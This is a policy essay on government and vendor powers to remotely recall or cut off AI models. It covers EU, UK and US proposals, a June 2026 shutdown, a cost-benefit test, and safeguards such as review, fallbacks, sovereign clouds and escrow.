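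For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to recall a model, comply with the Act, or reduce a serious risk across the EU. It can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

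The Commission would normally have to gather information and perhaps evaluate the model first, so this procedure seems better suited to a problem that develops over weeks than to a sudden emergency. These steps would also make a mistaken recall less likely. The power applies to the EU market, so an American vendor could comply with a request by disabling its model in Europe while customers elsewhere kept using it.

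### The British amendment

In Britain, the Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel proposed letting a minister shut down whole data centres. Computer Weekly reported that ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, backed the proposal. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists 11 other supporters, one an independent and the rest from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru.

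The minister could use these "last-resort powers" against a data centre or an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or human life. Unlike H.R. 9917, the amendment would let the minister act before the worst harm occurred.

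Its safeguards are also better in some ways. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both houses. Data centres would have to hold regular emergency exercises and review what had gone wrong before they reopened. If the government switched systems off because it suspected an operator was breaking the rules, the High Court could cancel the measure or order compensation. The text doesn't provide the same remedy against an ordinary shutdown direction, although an operator could presumably ask a court to review one.

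Closing a data centre is a crude way to stop one model because it also shuts down the other systems in the building. A-Team Insight warns that losing trading and settlement systems this way might create new risks in financial markets. The amendment also allows a narrower order against a single AI system.

The Commons debated the amendment on 16 June, four days after the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. MPs voted on three other amendments to the bill that day but not on Sobel's. The bill then went to the House of Lords, where UK Parliament lists amendments for committee debate in early September. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the government rejected calls for a kill switch that month. The title's objection has some force, because a British minister could close a data centre in London but not one in Texas.

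### Would a compulsory switch worry other governments more?

For hosted models, H.R. 9917 would add little to what the US government can already do, as the June shutdown showed. A public law that defines the incidents it covers might be less alarming than a private letter from the Commerce Secretary, because a French minister could read in advance what would justify a shutdown and would know that the law didn't single out foreigners. But the bill would leave export controls and sanctions in place, so the government could still send another letter like the one in June even if no covered incident had occurred.

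The bill could also make it harder for American companies to sell to European governments. Under the EU's draft cloud law, an American-owned provider at the second assurance level would have to show that no foreign state could disrupt its service. That would be hard to prove while a federal law required the company to keep the means of disruption and set a penalty of $20 million a day for refusing to use them.

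The effect on customer-hosted models could be worse. The bill requires a company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", but doesn't specify where the model runs. If CISA applied this only to the vendor's own servers, a foreign ministry could keep a static copy that nobody in America could stop. If it applied this to every installed copy, vendors would have to add expiring licences or some other remote control, and the ministry would lose its best protection. The Pentagon would presumably object too, since its static copy of Claude has no such remote control. California's phrase "controlled by the developer" would have avoided most of this problem.

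British MPs expressed hopes and fears about kill switches in the June debate, which grouped Sobel's amendment with proposals on digital sovereignty. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited the loss of Fable 5 as a reason to worry about Britain's dependence on American cloud companies. Another MP warned that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Later that day, the Commons voted 255 to 77 against requiring a national digital sovereignty strategy, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

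## When a vendor should keep the switch, and under what limits

Congress may soon require American vendors to keep remote control over their models, and some foreign governments may refuse to buy any model that allows it. Each could be right about a different model, because remote control over a consumer chatbot does more good and less harm than the same control over an army's translation tool.

### Weighing recalls against cut-offs

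As a rough test, keeping the switch is worthwhile when p × H is greater than q × L:

- p is the chance, in any year, of a defect that calls for a recall.
- H is the harm that a remote recall would prevent.
- q is the chance, in any year, of a wrongful or mistaken cut-off.
- L is the loss from such a cut-off.

H should exclude any harm that a slower method would also prevent. If a vendor has three customers and can phone them all within ten minutes, a remote switch adds little.

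To illustrate the test with invented figures, suppose a model has a 2% chance each year of a defect that calls for a recall, and the recall would prevent $500 million of harm. The switch prevents an average of $10 million of harm a year. If there is also a 5% chance each year of a wrongful cut-off that would cost customers $100 million, the average loss is $5 million a year. That is less than the harm prevented, so the vendor should keep the switch.

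Now suppose the customer is a large hospital network that would lose $400 million in a cut-off. The average loss rises to $20 million a year, so the network would be better off if nobody could stop the model remotely. But if it prepares a fallback that reduces the loss from a cut-off to $50 million, the average falls to $2.5 million a year. The switch then brings a net gain of $7.5 million a year, so it is worth keeping if the fallback costs less than that to maintain.

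Most limits on a switch lower either q, the chance of a wrongful cut-off, or L, the loss it would cause. Rules about who may use the switch and when lower q, while fallbacks and local copies lower L.

### What the test leaves out

The formula adds up losses without regard to who bears them. If a vendor shut down a model because criminals were using it to break into banks, a hospital in Lyon would lose its record search to make banks elsewhere safer. The total might favour the shutdown, but the hospital would have a fair claim to a say in the decision, or at least to help with its costs.

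The formula is also hard to apply to catastrophic risks. A one in 100,000 yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster is worth $100 million a year, which would justify almost any switch. At one in ten million, it is worth $1 million a year, which is less than the hospital network's possible losses. Nobody can tell from experience which probability is right. Caution is reasonable for models that could plausibly cause such a disaster, but the same argument shouldn't justify a switch on a tool that searches patients' records.

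The chance of a wrongful cut-off also rises once other people can command the switch. A vendor might rarely cut anyone off by mistake, but a government could order a cut-off, or a thief could cause one with stolen credentials. In the first example, the answer reverses if q rises from 5% to 12%, because the average loss is then $12 million. A government has more reason to threaten a cut-off when it would badly hurt the customer, so a good fallback may lower q as well as L.

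There are too few public cases to estimate q for any real vendor, so the test is more useful for showing which number an argument depends on than for settling the argument.

### Graduated response

A government that can only ignore a dangerous model or shut it down will sometimes shut it down for lack of a milder option. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes four levels of response to security problems in advanced models:

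- A narrow jailbreak could require a patch and monitoring.
- A model that gives moderate help to people who misuse it could stay available on conditions, with narrower access and more detailed logs.
- A dangerous ability behind safeguards that people can bypass would lead to temporary restrictions, controlled access and compulsory repairs.
- An acute threat to national security would trigger an emergency order and a classified review.

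Choosing the right level is the hard part. Anthropic described the Fable 5 finding as a narrow jailbreak, which belongs on the first level. Officials seem to have feared that it exposed the full abilities of Mythos, which would put it on the third or fourth. A shared scale for scoring jailbreaks, like the one Anthropic is drafting with other companies, would help, but only if officials accept the scores.

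Chavez applies the same idea to cutting off allies. He would allow a full cut-off only after lesser steps, such as throttling the service or handing it over under supervision, and even then he would keep AI systems for health care and other essential public services running. When the government restricts a whole model instead of a particular customer, he wants it to justify the order's breadth and choose the narrowest restriction that addresses the concern.

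His exception for health care makes sense when a hospital's government is in a dispute with Washington. It would be dangerous if the hospital's model were misreporting drug doses, because the essential service would then be causing the harm. In a recall, the hospital needs a working fallback rather than continued access to the defective model.

### Notice and reasons

A vendor that has to explain a suspension before it takes effect will catch some of its own mistakes. If Anthropic had given Belo a day's warning and a specific reason, Belo might have cleared itself before 60 people lost access. Even a few hours' notice can help. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that some businesses had built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 into their production work, which stopped mid-task when the models disappeared.

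Chavez would let the US government cut off an ally only on specific grounds, including evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, prohibited military use, serious security breaches and the theft of model weights. The government would normally have to warn the ally first and give it a chance to fix the problem. It would also have to name the law it was using, so that nobody could claim the vendor had made the decision. That rule would have prevented much of the argument over who disconnected the ICC's prosecutor.

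The US government has allowed orderly transitions before. Chavez mentions that after banning the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, it let American users receive updates for a time, and that it licensed the Chinese company Huawei to keep existing networks running. But officials granted both as favours and could have refused.

A customer who is using a model to plan cyberattacks could spend the notice period extracting as much from it as possible. Chavez therefore allows a faster procedure for emergencies, but wants "emergency" defined narrowly, since officials in a hurry will be tempted to call everything an emergency. A vendor recalling a model for a dangerous defect should also stop it without notice and explain why immediately.

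### Independent review

Rasser's four levels depend on someone outside the dispute checking the facts. He wants Congress to create an independent agency for AI security, built around CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. If a threat were credible and urgent, the agency could begin a 72-hour review and then issue a temporary order. It would have to publish a written determination within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, a court could review the result, and the order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

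Seventy-two hours is a short time to judge a model that its developer may have tested for months. Rasser answers that the agency would check only one specific claim, and could compare it with results from a 30-day review before the model's release. Under his timetable, a review that started when Anthropic received the June letter would have ended on Monday evening, 15 June. By then someone would have had to run the Amazon researchers' test and decide whether it showed anything serious.

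But his timetable might not have shortened the shutdown. If the agency had confirmed the danger and kept the models offline, it could have taken until about 12 July to explain itself, nearly two weeks after the real controls ended. The 30-day limit is better than none, but it is too long for a full shutdown of a model that hospitals use. A shorter deadline for the most severe measures would fit better with the rest of his proposal.

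The agency would also need far more money. According to Rasser, CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, while one estimate of the cost of a properly equipped body is $84 million a year. He would protect the agency from political and commercial pressure with fixed, staggered terms for its leaders, several competing outside evaluators, and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. A determined administration might still influence the agency, but would at least have to put its reasons in writing.

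A foreign hospital might not trust even an independent American agency. Rasser suggests that allied governments could recognise one another's security evaluations, which would give them some insight into the American findings but no right to appeal. H.R. 9917 would also let only the vendor contest an order, so customers would need a separate right to be heard.

A national agency doesn't need to rule on an ordinary account suspension. The contract could name an arbitrator who has to rule within two days, and require the account to be restored automatically if there is no ruling.

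### Shared authorisation

Another way to prevent a rash shutdown is to require two parties to approve it. The vendor might hold one signing key and a trustee in the customer's country the other. A customer-hosted model would then shut down only if both had signed the order. Petrie recommended something similar for locks on chips.

Cloud companies offer a version of this for access to data. Microsoft (2026) told Swiss customers that staff living in Europe would approve and watch, in real time, any remote access by its engineers to systems holding European customers' data. A log that is hard to alter would record each visit. *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company began to roll out oversight by European partners in October. An outside partner is a better check than a Microsoft employee, who may find it hard to refuse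 an instruction from head office. These arrangements control who can get into the systems, but Microsoft has not offered customers a veto over a shutdown.

For a hosted model, such a veto would depend on the vendor keeping its promise, because the vendor could still disconnect its own servers. The veto could also leave patients at risk if a model were giving wrong doses at night and the trustee didn't answer the phone.

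A compromise would let the vendor act alone for 72 hours and require the second party's approval to continue after that. The vendor could recall a dangerous model at once but couldn't keep a customer cut off for weeks under the pretext of a recall.

### Fallback versions

Keeping an earlier version of the same model as a fallback protects against a defect in the new one, but not against a suspension of the whole account, like Belo's.

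For some tasks, the fallback is much weaker than the main model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test that British and American government institutes ran in July 2026 on Kimi K3, then a new open-weight model from Moonshot. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the break-in once in ten attempts, while the best American models finished it six or seven times.

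A security team that used a model to look for weaknesses in its own network would probably have noticed a similar difference. The gap may have been smaller in everyday use, because the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, which ordinary customers can't do. The gap is also closing, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

The same government may be able to stop both the main model and the fallback. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) notes that the United States has reportedly considered restricting its own use of Chinese open models. If the United States asked its allies to do the same, it could influence a British hospital's use of both an American main model and a Chinese fallback.

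Fallbacks may fail most often because nobody has practised using them. At least once a year, a hospital should switch to its fallback on a quiet day to see what breaks.

### Customer-held keys

A customer can encrypt its data and keep the keys on hardware it owns. Singal (2026), in *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow*, reports that Microsoft made this generally available in October for the root keys, which protect all the others. The customer then has a kind of switch of its own, because it can withdraw its keys and make the stored data unreadable to Microsoft.

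Such keys don't keep an AI model running, and they create a new way to fail. If the machine that holds the keys breaks down and the hospital has no spare, it has locked itself out.

If the customer or a local trustee holds the key to a customer-hosted model's encrypted weights, the vendor can't cut off the model by withholding the key. Vendors will be reluctant to agree to this, because the same key could help a thief copy the model.

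### Local copies and sovereign clouds

Running a model on local machines is the most direct way to escape a remote switch, but the customer also needs control of the software that starts the machines, checks accounts and assigns work (the control plane). Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) estimates that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. If the foreign companies that run the rest restricted access, servers in Britain could become unusable.

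American cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services that deal with this problem to different degrees.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. InfoQ's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud amid Questions about U.S. Legal Jurisdiction* (2026) puts the investment at €7.8 billion. Amazon's other European data centres rely on a control plane in the United States, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, but the new cloud has its own. Amazon's German subsidiaries operate it with staff who live in the EU. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes an advisory board of five EU citizens, at least two of them with no connection to Amazon. AWS says the service is designed to run indefinitely if it loses its connection to the rest of the world.

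The Cloud Security Alliance describes this cloud as having no ties to the United States "beyond corporate ownership". But Amazon, the parent company, still has to obey American orders and could instruct its German subsidiary to do the same. Turner, a technology journalist, reports Amazon's claim that the cloud could keep running even if the United States imposed certain restrictions. Its engineering may well allow that. Whether the German managers would defy Amazon depends on the law and on the managers themselves, and no public case has tested it.

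Google has two products that separate the customer further. Google's *Sovereign Cloud* says that Google Cloud Dedicated, which a local partner operates, is designed to run for up to 12 months after losing its connection to Google. The air-gapped version has no connection to Google. According to Google, this version can include Gemini models, and the customer or a company it chooses can operate it indefinitely, while Google can neither access it remotely nor shut it down.

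Microsoft's Foundry Local also lets some approved customers run large AI models on their own hardware with no outside connection. This gives customers of an American company a real alternative to its hosted service, though a hospital would need expensive machines and staff to maintain them.

All these products make it harder for the vendor to cut a customer off, but they also slow remote recall. The vendor should therefore have a duty to warn every such customer. To replace the vendor protection it has given up, the customer should name a person, on call day and night, who can stop the model.

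### Code held in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds a copy of a vendor's software and releases it to customers if a specified event occurs, such as the vendor's bankruptcy. An escrowed copy of Moxie's server software could have spared parents from depending on the goodwill of the robot's former engineers. Woodward and Rogoyski think leading AI laboratories are also fragile because they depend on continued investment, but the two expect another company to buy a failing laboratory.

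Microsoft has promised something close to escrow. In April 2025 it said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give its European partners the legal right to use them if a court required the company to suspend services. Ten months later it was still telling Swiss customers that it "will store" the copies, so it is unclear whether they were already in Switzerland. *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026) announced Microsoft's partnership with Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, to keep services running in a crisis.

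To run the service, the partners would need data centres, trained staff, customers' data and practice in running the system, as well as the code. For an AI model they would also need the weights, which Microsoft's pledge doesn't mention. Microsoft may have no right to hand over the weights of OpenAI's models. An old copy of the code might also fail to work with current data.

The partner should hold a current copy of the code, and the right to use it, before any sanctions order is issued, because the order may forbid Microsoft to help. Once a year, the partner should try starting a small hospital's service from that copy.

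### Guarantees between governments

An agreement with a vendor's government might stop that government from ordering a cut-off, which a contract with the vendor can't do. Chavez suggests trying this in the American AI Exports Program, through which Washington supports selected sales of American AI abroad. Each deal would include his rules on cut-offs, and the vendor would have to provide continuity plans and a way for the buyer to leave. The rules would protect only allies and trusted partners that met their own security commitments.

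A president could withdraw such a guarantee unless Congress made it law. Chavez argues that breaking a public promise would still be damaging. That is probably true, but it may not reassure a hospital during a trade war. Woodward and Rogoyski are less hopeful. They point to Galileo, the satellite navigation system Europe built despite decades of alliance with Washington, because it could never fully trust the United States to keep the GPS signal on. They think assurances about AI are even harder to believe, because private companies own the models and have duties to shareholders and creditors.

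The US government has shown little interest so far. Reiners writes that the US has only tightened its controls on advanced models since G7 leaders discussed a trusted-partner scheme in June.

Guarantees are one of five recommendations that Woodward and Rogoyski make to Britain, which has strong AI researchers but few developers of leading models. The University of Surrey lists them:

1. Run advanced AI locally, instead of trying to build a British rival to the leading models.
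2. Record the possible loss of access in national risk registers and in the terms of public contracts.
3. Negotiate guarantees of access between governments, not through commercial contracts.
4. Invest in the AI capability that a medium-sized country can afford, especially in training people.
5. Keep spending on basic cybersecurity.

The second is cheap and useful. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that ordinary continuity plans assume the vendor will restore a failed service, which it can't do if the law requires it to withdraw that service. The first and third support each other, since a country with a working local copy has less to fear if a guarantee fails. The fifth would be worthwhile even if nobody ever used a switch, because the AI-assisted attacks known so far mostly exploited old weaknesses such as unpatched software.

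The Oxford researchers have a more ambitious proposal. They want Britain to build advanced models with Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and others, much as European countries built Airbus together. If that succeeded, Britain would share in the decision to stop a model. The project would take years, so hospitals would need local copies and fallbacks in the meantime.

### What a government order does to each limit

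If the US government orders an American vendor to stop serving a hospital in Lyon, some limits on the vendor's switch can delay the order, and a few can keep working despite it.

| Limit | Effect after a binding order |
|---|---|
| Graduated response, notice and independent review | Can delay or narrow the order, but only if the law imposes them on the government |
| Shared authorisation | Can delay it until the vendor finds a way round the second party |
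| Fallback | Survives if neither its supplier nor its host has to obey the order |
| Customer-held data keys | Keep the data unreadable, but the service stops |
| Separate European cloud with an American owner | Can delay the order, perhaps for a long time, but the owner must still obey |
| Disconnected local copy | Survives if it needs no licence renewal, but updates and support stop |
| Code in escrow | Can survive if a partner beyond the order's reach already holds it |
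| Guarantee between governments | Can prevent the order, for as long as the government keeps its word |

Microsoft's promise to sue is a way to delay a shutdown. Its contracts with European governments and the European Commission commit it to "promptly and vigorously" contest any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. But it would have to obey the order during the case unless a judge suspended the order. The promise also may not cover an order against one person, such as the sanctions on the ICC's prosecutor, which did not suspend Microsoft's European operations.

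A delay is useful if it lasts longer than the customer needs to move to a fallback. If the hospital in Lyon takes three weeks to start its fallback, a 72-hour delay leaves it without a service for most of that time, while Google's 12 months would be more than enough.

### Six hard cases

The table gives a judgment for each case, assuming the vendor can meet the limits in the last column. If the vendor can't, the judgment could change.

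| Case | Should the vendor keep remote control? | Limits that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | Yes. A defect can reach millions of people, and most users can manage without it for a few days | Notice before retirement, a quick appeal against suspension, and export of the user's data |
| Hospital system | Yes, if the hospital has a tested fallback | Immediate recall for dangerous defects, but notice and outside review before any cut-off |
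| AI-guided tractor | Only over the automated functions | Manual driving always works, and the owner can reset an anti-theft lock |
| Classified military deployment | No | A static local copy, the army's own off switch, defect warnings, and tests of each new version |
| Model with dangerous cyber abilities | Yes, and the vendor should host it | Graduated response, fast independent review, and continued access for vetted defenders, including allies |
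| Open weights before release | Nobody can keep it after release | Independent tests and a period as a hosted model before the weights become public |

The tractor shows why it helps to divide a product into functions. If the steering software stopped recognising people in tall crops, the maker should be able to disable that software on every machine the same day. The farmer could still drive by hand and bring in the harvest. Disabling the whole tractor would add little safety and might cost the farmer a year's income. The shutdown should also take effect only after the tractor has stopped somewhere safe, because halting it on a level crossing would create a new danger.

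With the army's model, the main worry is that a cut-off in the middle of a battle could lead to deaths. The harm from a defect could also be large, but the army's own officers can stop the model once they hear of the defect, so the vendor's remote switch adds less protection than it would for a clinic. This reasoning fails if the army ignores the vendor's warnings.

For the cyber model, the value of the switch falls over time. In the July test, Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. Withdrawing the leading models at that time would have deprived attackers of a real advantage. Once open models can do the same work, withdrawing closed models mainly inconveniences defenders. Any restriction should therefore expire on a fixed date unless a reviewer finds that it still makes a difference.

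Open weights are the hardest case because the developer can't undo publishing them. With the invented 2% yearly chance of a serious defect, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 18%, and people may keep using their copies that long. But q is close to zero for a hospital that runs the model on its own machines. For a small model that searches records, that benefit outweighs the risk of a defect. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, H is so large that the developer should host it, and should not publish the weights unless independent tests give strong reason to think it can't provide that help.
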